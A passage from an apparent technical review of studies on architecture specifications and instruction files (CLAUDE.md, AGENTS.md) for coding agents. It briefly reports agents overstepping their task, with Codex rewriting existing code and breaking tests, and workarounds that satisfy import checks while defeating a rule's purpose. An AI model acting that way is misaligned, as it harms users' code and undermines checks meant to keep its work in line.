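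Model judges do better with narrower questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well agents design software specifications, scores responses against individual pass-or-fail criteria. A single model judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as the two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). A team that wants a model to review its architecture should ask specific questions, such as "does notifications read the orders table?", instead of asking for a mark out of ten.

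### Whether a written architecture helps at all

The researchers also gave Sonnet a prompt with the same features, routes and data fields but no architecture. In each of three runs, it built a working backend with all 25 routes, but it wrote a flat set of request handlers that shared one data store, with no event bus. The judge gave these runs an average score of 5.08, compared with 8.42 for the runs whose prompt described the architecture in prose.

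This gap of 3.34 points is much larger than the variation among the prose runs, which all scored between 8.25 and 8.50. However, the gap largely measures whether Sonnet reproduced a design that nobody had shown it.

| Score | Prose architecture | No architecture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the constraints | 8.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Adherence to the architecture | 7.67 | 3.00 | 4.67 |
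| Completeness | 9.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| Code quality | 9.00 | 7.33 | 1.67 |

The top two rows make up nearly three quarters of the total gap, but the gaps in those rows were almost inevitable, because an agent can only follow an architecture it has seen or guessed. The completeness row also looks suspect, because both groups covered every route and the judge still took off two points. Code quality is the row least tied to the hidden design, so its gap of 1.67 points is the best estimate of a real benefit. Even so, the judge may have given higher scores to code that looked like the specification.

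The runs that were not given an architecture scored 96.8% on the compliance program, although their design lacked the event bus at the centre of the specification. The program can therefore miss major departures from the specification. The experiment also did not test whether the event bus was a good idea. One shared data store may be adequate for a backend of this size, and only later changes to the system would show which design was easier to work with.

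The baseline shows that Sonnet follows a written architecture and does not invent an elaborate one on its own. The first result matters for the shop, whose owner already has a design and wants the agent to follow it.

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because it measured behaviour and structure separately, using 29 Python libraries. For each library, a language model used the dependencies and project files to write a statement of intent, a list of requirements and an architecture document. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then rebuilt the library from scratch, seeing either only the intent or all three documents. In both conditions, it also received the names that the tests needed and 30% of the tests.

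The extra documents barely changed how the rebuilt libraries behaved. The libraries passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without the documents and 35.8% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The step limit may have held the agent back, since 69% of the runs used all 1,000 of their allowed steps. The documents did bring the libraries' structure closer to the original. Sas and colleagues compared the modules in each rebuilt library with those in the original, leaving out the ones the agent already knew about. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The agent created more of the original modules, but its grouping of functions and classes was no closer to the original.

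This is better evidence that documents shape the structure, but it has the same limit as the judge's scores. Resemblance to the original measures how closely the agent followed the documents, and the original may not have been well designed.

### Specifications that are nearly code

Golatkar and colleagues tested the idea behind TypeScript contracts on newer models and much more software. Their format, which they call a skeleton, contains a program's real modules, data types and function headers without the function bodies. Some versions add a contract to each function, such as "if the loan succeeds, reduce the available copies by the number lent", or rules that several functions must jointly follow.

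Their argument for writing down structure starts from the fact that tests and examples describe only behaviour. How many tests a program needs depends on its structure, and if the agent picks the structure, nobody can know in advance how many are enough. Suppose a program receives ten yes-or-no inputs and reports whether the number of yeses is odd:

- **Structure A** always computes the right answer, except that it may contain one special case that is wrong for a single combination of inputs. There are 1,024 possible programs of this kind. Each test can rule out only one wrong program, so certainty takes 1,023 tests.
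- **Structure B** may use all the inputs or ignore some of them. There are again 1,024 possible programs, but a well-chosen test rules out half of those that remain, so ten tests are enough.

The example is contrived, so it proves that the gap can be this large, not that it usually is. A second result formally proves that, as in the shop's case, no number of tests on outputs can show the agent which of two identically behaving programs the owner wants, so the owner has to state the structure.

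In the main experiment, four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B) rebuilt 35 programs from the SlopCodeBench benchmark and 13 Python libraries. Given only a task description, they passed on average 71.7% of the hidden tests for the programs and 29.0% for the libraries. Given the structural specifications, they passed 89.2% and 74.2%. Detailed descriptions of behaviour, with no structure, added at most 9.4 percentage points.

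Prose architecture documents helped less than skeletons. On a subset of nine projects, Golatkar and colleagues added the document's five layers one after another, which made the agent's input four to seven times longer. Test results rose from 61% to 71% on one group and from 40.1% to 52.8% on the other, but stayed below those from the best skeletons on the same projects. The cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained most. It went from 21.1% to 79.5% on the libraries, within about eight points of the best result from the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly a twenty-sixth of the cost. The August experiment also found that structure helps weaker models catch up, but it had far fewer runs.

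When Golatkar and colleagues added contracts that were correct but excessively detailed, the pass rate fell, especially for smaller models. Adding rules has its own drawbacks, discussed in a later section.

Golatkar and colleagues generated each skeleton from the finished program that the agent had to rebuild, so it contained a correct solution's data types and function boundaries. The owner of a new shop has no such program to generate a skeleton from. The hidden tests also came from the finished program, so part of the gain must come from extra information about the answer. Another of their experiments suggests that this information doesn't explain the whole gain. On 20 tasks from a different benchmark, the agent could run the original program as often as it liked and observe everything it did, and adding a skeleton still raised the pass rate from 64.0% to 70.9%.

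Skeletons also reduced structural erosion, from 0.66 to 0.56 for the programs and from 0.41 to 0.24 for the libraries. One would expect this if the agent keeps to the function boundaries it receives. The drop is some evidence that a specification can improve structure on a measure that does not simply check for resemblance.

### When two rules conflict

The rules in a specification can conflict, and the format affects how easily people notice. Suppose the shop adopts the event bus from the August experiment. Under its two rules, modules may communicate only by announcing events, and only the orders module may read the orders table. When the notifications module receives an event showing that a refund has been paid, it needs the customer's address. It can't query the table, and it can't call a function in the orders module, because a direct call is not an event.

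An agent has several ways out:

- Notifications calls the orders interface anyway, which breaks the rule about events.
- Payments includes the address in its announcement, so payments must get the address from somewhere.
- Orders listens for refunds, adds the address and announces a second event, which keeps both rules and adds a step that can fail.
- A router outside both modules fetches the address and passes it along, which satisfies an import check and defeats the purpose of the rules.

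Prose such as "modules communicate through events where possible" lets the agent choose the first option without anyone noticing. If a diagram has an arrow from notifications to orders, it appears to permit a call that the numbered constraint below it forbids, and the agent has to guess which has priority. With a typed interface, the functions and events its author included settle the conflict. If it contains the function getContactEmail, the agent will probably call it, and if it contains only events, the agent has to find a workaround. The router that coordinated several services itself in the August experiment was one such workaround.

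A better specification puts the exception next to the rule: "Modules communicate through events. Reading data through another module's interface is allowed; changing it is not." The writer should also tell the agent to stop and ask if two rules cannot both be followed. Tracing one real request through the rules beforehand, as with the refund here, is an easy way to find these conflicts.

### Who writes the specification

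Writing all this takes time, but another agent could do it. In *Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents*, Jin (2026) found that machine-written descriptions can help an agent find code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to locate the right code for 15 tasks in a project of 43,000 lines. It got 80% right with no description, 100% with an automatically generated one of about 170 lines, and 87% with a 698-line version that a person had refined. The difference between the last two scores could be chance, and finding code is much easier than designing it. In a test on another project, Jin compared three formats and detected no difference between them, as in the August experiment with the same model.

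General-purpose agents can be poor at drawing the architecture, though. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (2026) compared 13 set-ups for producing architecture diagrams, and Claude Code did worst.

Earlier, the A-SAW workflow served as a model for recording rejected alternatives. It also gives a detailed picture of how a company can let an agent draft the architecture and keep people responsible for it. Klatt and colleagues built it around a catalogue that gives every part of the system one official identifier, with a prefix for its type. In the shop, the orders database might be CD_orders. The steps are:

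1. The author puts the inputs for a new feature, such as requirements and supplier documents, in a folder.
2. The agent reads the folder, the catalogue, the current diagrams of the whole system and a template with worked examples. It has no access to anything else.
3. It drafts the document, referring to parts only by their catalogue identifiers and proposing a new identifier where it needs one.
4. An automatic review flags identifiers missing from the catalogue and template sections that are still empty.
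5. The architect checks the diagrams and the reasoning, and a chief architect or the system's owner checks that the design fits the rest of the system. Both must sign.

The clearest improvement was in consistency. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of the documents' scores fell from 19.2 for the older human-written documents to 3.8 for the agent's drafts. The drafts were weakest in traceability, the links from each decision to the requirements and code behind it. The agent could not reach the company's issue tracker, so seven of the 13 drafts had no references to tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the scoring, and models from the same family wrote most of the drafts, so the scores may be generous. The agent also regenerated documents only for features that people had already designed, so its ability to design new ones well remains untested.

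All 13 practitioners who tried the workflow reported getting first drafts faster, often in minutes instead of days. Their work shifted to checking the drafts. One estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft takes at least a day. Another used to review whether a solution would work in production and now checks whether the arrows point the right way. Nine of the 13 found or suspected an error, and one draft described the wrong component altogether. The other four all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for the review.

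This is a risk for any team that hands over the writing to save time. If the reviewer is rushed or new to the system, a wrong arrow becomes a rule that the coding agent may follow. Sas and colleagues found a similar weakness in their recovered documents, which a model judge rated clear and consistent but scored much lower for correctness.

Another reason for a person to decide the rules is that an agent deriving the architecture from existing code describes the code as it is. If an earlier agent has already made the notifications module query the orders table, the new document may show an arrow from notifications to that table, and the next agent will treat the query as part of the design. Only someone who knows that the orders module should own its data can tell that the arrow should be deleted.

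## Instruction files that every session loads

An architecture specification covers one build. When the shop's owner makes an unrelated request a month later, the agent starts with an empty context window and has to be given the rule about the orders table again. Teams usually put such rules in an instruction file in the repository. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md, which is becoming a shared format across tools.

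Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md for coding standards, workflows and project architecture, and developers do use it for architecture. Ghimire and Damian cite surveys that found the topic in 68.1% of 2,303 instruction files and in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files. For the shop, a short file might read:

```
Modules live in src/: catalogue, orders, payments, notifications.

- Only orders may read or write the orders table.
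  Other modules call src/orders/interface.ts.
- src/payments/reports/ still breaks this rule. We are
  moving it. Do not copy it.

Before changing refunds, read docs/refunds.md.
```

### How the file reaches the model

The scaffold presents the file to the model as an instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt, the standing instructions from the tool's maker, and adds a line telling the model to follow the file exactly. Codex puts AGENTS.md in a similar message without that emphasis. The model receives the project's code as the output of a tool call when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text planted in a file or web page can't take over the agent.

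Even so, Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration.

The file also adds to the cost of each session. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), its content stays in the prompt on every round of the loop. Prompt caching keeps this fairly cheap. Anthropic charges full price for the file on the first request of a session and a much lower rate on requests that follow closely.

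The demand on the model's attention is harder to avoid, because each line competes with the task, the code and all the other lines. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines and warns that models follow longer files less reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a controlled study of four features of file structure, found no benefit from rearranging the file, but it did find that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. A rule that the agent read at the start may therefore have less effect by the time it writes the refund query.

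### Whether the files help agents finish tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents the same tasks with and without an instruction file. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues from popular Python projects with no such file, and from a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, which has 138 issues from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Each agent generated the model-written files with its own tool's recommended set-up command. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the agent's patch passed every test.

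| Tasks | Instruction file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXBENCH | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXBENCH | Model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXBENCH | Developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

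Averaged over the four agents, model-written files lowered success by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37), and developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Chance could explain each of these changes. Success was about four points higher with developer-written files than with model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this is weak evidence because it is the lowest of four p-values and would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

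The increase in cost was much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The text itself accounts for little of this, since the developers' files averaged only 641 words and cost did not depend on length. Agents cost more because they followed the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests, search more and read more files. For example, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Deleting the testing section from the model-written files made GPT-5.2 16% to 21% cheaper, with no significant change in success.

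Descriptions of the codebase did not help much either. Nearly all the files written by Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Qwen contained an overview, but agents with a file did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the overviews repeated what agents could already read elsewhere. When they tested this by deleting all other documentation from the projects, model-written files raised success by about 2.7 points. They advise developers to include only what the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. Under that advice, the shop's file would include its ownership rule but probably not a list of its folders.

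### Loading everything or pointing to documents

A team can load all its guidance in every session, or load a short file that tells the agent where to find the rest. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared the two approaches on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no guidance, with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, and with a folder of topic files plus a hint to consult them.

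| Guidance | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file, always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files, read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri also used equivalence testing, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference in a small experiment and so can't show that guidance makes no difference. Equivalence testing checks whether the whole plausible range for the true difference lies within a set margin, such as 10 points either way. Every difference fell within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex.

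These bounds are less reassuring than they seem because most tasks passed in every run or failed in every run, whatever the guidance, so most of the differences were zero and the plausible range was narrow. The results might have been different with harder or easier tasks. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a real 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri says the experiment did not have enough statistical power to establish equivalence.

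The comparison between the two ways of delivering guidance is also muddled, because the topic files matched AGENTS.md in only one project. In the other two, they were automatically generated and had roughly 10 and 18 times as many words. The extra material did not raise the pass rate, but the experiment can't separate the effect of pointing to files from the effect of having more to read.

Guidance seemed to change how Claude Code worked on one project, whose AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with AGENTS.md loaded and 1.67 times with topic files. Attempts became about 24% shorter. These results come from only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving.

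Khatri also examined four failures where the agent came close to succeeding, and attributed all of them to a lack of skill, not missing knowledge. One of them doesn't fit that explanation very well. The tests required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. A sentence in the instruction file could state which of these two designs to use. The project's real file did not help, but Khatri did not test files written for a particular task.

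Whether architectural information belongs in the file that always loads depends on whether the agent will know that it needs it. An agent working on refunds can follow a pointer to a document about refunds, but an agent about to query the orders table from notifications doesn't know that it is breaking a rule, so it has no reason to look one up. Such rules belong in the file that always loads, and their explanations can go in separate documents. A later section describes how OpenAI arranged a large repository in a similar way.

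Claude Code has two ways to load instructions only for certain files. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when the agent reads files there, and path-scoped rules load only when it works with matching files. If the shop's owner uses either one to tie the ownership rule to the orders folder, an agent that writes the query in the notifications folder may never see it. The rule has to load where an agent is likely to break it. Splitting a long CLAUDE.md into imported files doesn't reduce what each session loads, because Claude Code loads the imports along with it.

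### How well the files describe the code

Guidance about architecture is useful only if it describes the code accurately, or if the agent can tell that it describes a goal. Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement in 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. Path claims name a folder or file, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". Dependency rules restrict which parts of the code may import which other parts.

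To check path claims, a program collected everything in the files that looked like a repository path, including entries in folder diagrams, and looked for it in the project. It could not find 5.3% of 41,090 claims. Many of these were examples or misread text, so Ghimire and Damian reviewed 180 of the missing claims by hand and found that 42% were real errors. The estimated error rate is therefore 2.2%, similar to the 3.5% for README files. Slightly more than half of the errors were there from the start, for instance because a planned folder was never built, and the rest came from claims that had gone out of date.

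Developers or their agents often kept the paths current. Of the claims that became outdated, 61% were corrected or removed, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. However, the study followed the typical claim for under two months, so it may have missed claims that take longer to become outdated.

Dependency rules took more steps to check:

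1. A keyword filter picked out 1,645 sentences with phrases such as "must not import".
2. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 357 of them as dependency rules and translated those it could into lists of folders and forbidden imports.
3. One of the researchers reviewed every translated rule, which left 184 rules in 115 projects that a program could check.
4. An ordinary program compared the rules with the import statements at the commit where each rule was written, and again at the end of the study.

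About half of the sentences could not be checked, often because they named parts of the system that did not match any folder. An agent may have the same trouble with them.

The code already broke 33 of the rules when developers wrote them. For 26 of these, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Developers later fixed the violations for hardly any of the broken rules. One project banned a standard Go library from its business code while 107 imports of it remained. Another banned Material UI, a library of interface components, and stated that it was removing it. Imports of the library fell from 132 to 74. Rules like these describe the architecture a team wants, but most instruction files don't mark them as goals.

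### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu tested how agents handle such contradictions. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file called for print statements where the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

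The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it and to report each conflict. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and never rewrote existing code.

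That sentence suits the situation Xu and Wu designed, where the code had changed and the file was out of date. It would do harm for most of the broken dependency rules. An agent told to trust the code would see 107 imports of the banned library and add one more. It is safer to write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, as Ghimire and Damian recommend and as the shop's file does for payments reports. The instruction to report conflicts is useful in either case.

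### What pass rates leave out

The main objection to the disappointing results on task success is that they measure only whether the agent solved the issue and ignore how it designed the solution. For example, both versions of the shop's refund email pass the tests. An instruction file that kept every query inside the right module could leave the pass rate unchanged, and would therefore appear useless in these experiments. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only task resolution.

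Controlled evidence shows that guidance can change code without changing test results. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the extra sentence reversed most of Claude Code's choices about conventions, but Claude Code passed the tests in all 160 runs, with and without the sentence. Sas and colleagues' rebuilt libraries, described earlier, came closer to the original module structure while passing about the same share of tests. But neither study shows that the code became easier to change, and Xu and Wu's conventions, such as how a program reports errors, are much smaller matters than module boundaries.

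Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs that check individual instructions, then ran them on commits made by agents. Of 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54% in every relevant commit and 37% in none. Only 40 of the instructions concerned architecture. Agents followed those 38% of the time on average and never followed at least half of them. The difference between architecture and other topics could be due to chance. Only 71% of the checking programs sampled for manual review worked correctly.

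Ghimire and Damian's figures look far better. After developers wrote their dependency rules, 7,480 commits touched code that the rules covered, and only 14 of them added a confirmed violation. Part of the difference probably comes from how violations were counted. Voria and colleagues' programs check whole files, not just the changed lines, so an old forbidden import could count against an agent that edited the same file. Ghimire and Damian count only new violations, but most of the commits had no reason to add a forbidden import. Neither figure shows how often an agent avoids a shortcut when one is available. The violation rate was higher in commits with visible traces of an agent (0.29%) than in the rest (0.16%), but 14 cases are too few to rule out chance.

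The largest study of code structure is *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that did not, and split the adopters by whether they had committed any configuration for AI tools, such as an instruction file. In projects where an agent was the first AI tool, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% without such configuration and by 27% with it. Warnings from code-analysis tools rose by 24% without it and by 14% with it. The configured projects also added more code, so writing less code doesn't explain their smaller rise in complexity.

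This result is what we would expect if instruction files improved structure, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating. The configured projects were more popular and more active, and their teams may have reviewed code more carefully or used stronger models. Some may have written their files only after adopting agents. The two complexity estimates are also imprecise. A rough calculation that treats them as independent puts the gap between them at about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could produce.

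The headline comparison also covers more than instruction files, because the configured group includes teams with specialised agents, reusable commands and multi-agent workflows. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also split all the adopters by type of configuration. Complexity rose by 54% in projects with no configuration and by 40% in projects that had only files such as rules, settings and coding standards. Projects with more elaborate set-ups showed no clear increase, but there were only 63 of them.

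## Following structural rules while making the program work

An agent can pass every test while ignoring a structural rule, or follow the rule but break the program. Four benchmarks from 2026 score both behaviour and structure on the same task, which is necessary to tell these failures apart.

### One backend under tighter rules

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the same web backend from scratch under different structural constraints. The backend serves a small publishing site with articles, comments, tags and user profiles. Every prompt contained the same API contract, a description of about 500 lines that fixes the 19 routes and what each one returns. Every prompt also named one of eight web frameworks, the libraries that receive requests and send replies. Some prompts then added up to three requirements:

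- **Layers.** The code must be in separate folders for request handlers, business logic, data access and data models, and each layer may depend only on the one below it.
- **Database.** The program must store its data in SQLite, which keeps everything in one file, or in PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.
- **Object-relational mapper (ORM).** The program must reach the database through a library that represents rows as objects, so that the code contains little or no SQL. Python tasks used SQLAlchemy and JavaScript tasks used Sequelize.

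An ORM needs a database, so there are ten valid combinations of requirements, which makes 80 tasks across the eight frameworks. The levels run from 0, with none of the requirements, to 3, with all three. Every task used the same specification format, whereas *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), the August experiment with 90 builds, varied only the format.

A test suite then sent each finished backend 32 requests in a fixed order and checked 291 assertions about the replies, for example that an article counts as a favourite after a user has marked it. Separate static verifiers, which analyse code without running it, checked each requirement. A run that broke a requirement scored zero, however well the program behaved.

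The table gives the percentage of assertions that the eight stronger set-ups passed. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 were run on only 16 of the 80 tasks because of the cost.

| Scaffold and model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
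| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

These set-ups lost 29.6 points on average between level 0 and level 3, which matches the 30 points that Dente and colleagues report for capable configurations. Ghimire and Damian cite a loss of 27 points, but the abstract of the version that Dente and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in October 2026 still gives 30. The lower figure may be an average over all eleven set-ups in the study, which is 26.6. That average includes three set-ups that scored low at level 0 and so had less room to fall.

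Few programs were completely correct. The best set-up at level 3 passed 78.6% of the assertions, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all of them. The decline was also uneven. GPT-5.2 recovered 21 points at the last step, when the prompt added the ORM. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the ORM made it clearer how the data was meant to be accessed. With only four tasks per level, the recovery could also be noise.

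### What each requirement cost

To separate the requirements, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that were identical except for one of them.

| Requirement added | Average change in assertions passed (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | −9.1 | 1.6 |
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 | 2.5 |
| SQLite | −14.3 | 2.5 |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sequelize | −0.6 | 2.2 |

Most of the loss came from the database, not the layering. The loss from the ORMs is indistinguishable from zero, but both sides of each ORM pair already had a database, so this measures the effect of replacing SQL with an ORM, not the effect of storing data.

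One likely reason for the large database effect is that level 0 prompts do not require a database. The server keeps running throughout the tests, so the program can keep its articles in memory and pass every assertion. Asking for PostgreSQL adds a component with its own connection, tables and queries. Real backends such as online shops need a database, so the level 0 scores overstate how well an agent would do on them without structural rules.

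Layering may also lower the score by more than 9.1 points when it is the first requirement. On the 16 tasks that every strong set-up attempted, the requirements were added in a fixed order. Averaged over the eight set-ups in the first table, the score fell 14.8 points with layers, a further 15.7 with PostgreSQL, and another 4.5 with the ORM. In most of the pairs behind the 9.1 figure, the program already had a database, and the score had already fallen. Both estimates show that layering lowers the score, but neither is precise, because the 16 tasks cover only four frameworks and MiniMax-M2.5 lost nothing from layering.

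### Obedient programs that fail

The agents usually built the structure that the verifiers checked for, but the programs then did not work correctly. When Dente and colleagues left the verifiers out of the scoring, the average loss was still 28 points. The term "constraint decay" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that agents gradually stop obeying the rules.

The verifiers are easy to satisfy, however. The layer verifier accepts a program with three of the four folders and flags only imports that point upward. It therefore passes a request handler that skips the business logic and reads directly from the data-access layer, although the prompt forbids this. This is the same kind of shortcut as notifications querying the orders table. The ORM verifier accepts any import of the right library, even if the program then runs its own SQL. Dente and colleagues point out that stricter checks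 could only have made the measured loss larger, but the low violation rate is not evidence that agents follow an architecture closely.

GPT-5.2 classified the failed runs of two models, and its labels for the logic errors matched a researcher's in 49 of 50 sampled cases. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, where the server started and had the right routes but gave wrong answers. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly half of the logic errors were in the data layer. Some queries ran but returned the wrong rows because of a bad join or filter or an operator the database does not support. Other queries were sound, but the program crashed because it misused the ORM. Only 1% of this model's failures were violations of a structural constraint. The analysis pooled all four levels, so it doesn't show which errors became more common as the requirements increased.

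The choice of framework mattered about as much as the requirements. Averaged over three models, both scaffolds and all levels, programs in Express, Koa and Flask passed about 50% of the assertions, while programs in Django passed 25%, FastAPI 24% and Hono 19%. Dente and colleagues attribute this to implicit conventions. In Express or Flask, the developer writes out what happens, while Django finds parts of the program by name and location, and FastAPI infers input checks from type declarations.

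That explanation doesn't cover Hono, which has an interface as small as Express's. Hono was made for a different kind of server and needs an adapter to run on Node.js, which the experiment required. Dente and colleagues suspect that adding this adapter is rare in training data. Fastify by default rejects a certain kind of request if its body is empty, and this caused half of MiniMax-M2.5's 20 logic errors.

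### Adding a feature to an existing backend

Real projects rarely start from nothing, so Dente and colleagues also made 20 tasks from five existing versions of the same backend, each of which already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM. They removed one or more features, such as commenting, which deleted between 161 and 2,604 lines. The agent received the API contract and one sentence asking it to restore the missing features, and had to infer the structure from the remaining code.

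GPT-5.2 restored full behaviour on 50% of the tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent and 55% with OpenHands, though it attempted each task only once. MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 47% and 38%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 17% and 13%. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 15% to 48% when the scaffold changed, a larger difference than most structural requirements made in the first experiment.

Dente and colleagues conclude that the difficulty does not arise just because agents are building from scratch. These agents often failed on a structured codebase, but the study did not test the same tasks without the structure, so we can't tell how much of the failure it caused. The verifiers also did not run on these tasks, so an agent that restored comments with queries in the wrong layer would have counted as successful.

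### Rules recovered from code review

The rules in Constraint Decay are generic, and any team could have written them. SWE-Shield, the benchmark from Yu and colleagues that supplied the conformance figures early on, uses rules that one project's reviewers stated while discussing real changes. Recovering them takes four steps:

1. A language model reads each review discussion six comments at a time and writes down every design suggestion with its reason.
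2. A program finds the code that the comment refers to in the first and final versions of the change, and a model judges whether the developers adopted the suggestion. Rejected suggestions stay on file as alternatives.
3. The system groups similar suggestions, and a model merges them into a design constraint, which consists of a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and the conditions under which each applies.
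4. The system links constraints to issues, either because a constraint came out of the review that resolved the issue or because its text resembles the change. Two annotators checked 2,458 of these links, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 1,787.

One constraint from Django requires a function that locks files to catch only the error that means another program holds the lock. The agents' patch caught a much broader class of errors, so it would also hide unrelated faults. Many of the constraints, like this one, are design rules in a broad sense, closer to error handling than to module boundaries.

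Whether an agent fixed an issue had little to do with whether it followed the structural rules. On the part of the benchmark with harder, larger changes, four models in the same scaffold passed the tests on 13% to 43% of issues and satisfied every applicable constraint on 39% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both, satisfying the constraints on 53% of the issues it solved and 48% of those it did not. Cramér's V, the statistic behind the near-zero association reported earlier, was at most 0.1157 in any set-up.

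On the easier part of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues classify 42% to 45% of all patches as passing the tests but violating the design. That group includes "neutral" patches, to which no constraint applied. Even if every neutral patch were subtracted from the group, the remaining violations would still be more than a quarter of the patches that passed the tests.

The same problem affects the association between passing the tests and satisfying the project's design. Yu and colleagues write that they left neutral patches out of the calculation, but their published values for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 match a calculation that counts neutral patches as violations. The model judges' errors, described earlier, would also pull any real association toward zero. Passing the tests is clearly a poor guide to whether a patch satisfies the design, but the exact strength of the association is less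 certain than reporting it to four decimal places implies.

Yu and colleagues then gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and the test pass rate fell for every model except GPT-5. In one case, the constraint required the agent to use the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. The revised patch used them, but not as its main path, and it still sometimes fell back on its own version.

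This was generous help, because some of the constraints came from the review of the change that resolved the issue. Even so, most violations remained, though some may not have been real, given the judges' error rate.

### Rules that a test can check

Executable tests avoid the problem of unreliable judges. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 303 repair tasks, each with one set of tests for the bug and another for a rule taken from code reviews of established Python projects. The researchers transferred each rule to a different project, where a model introduced a suitable bug. In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of number it can't store. According to the issue, the library should raise an error, and the rule requires the error message to name the type.

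Each task also comes with two reference repairs. One fixes the bug but breaks the rule, which shows that fixing the bug does not guarantee following the rule. The other does both. Four models attempted every task once with the rule in the prompt and once without it. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks.

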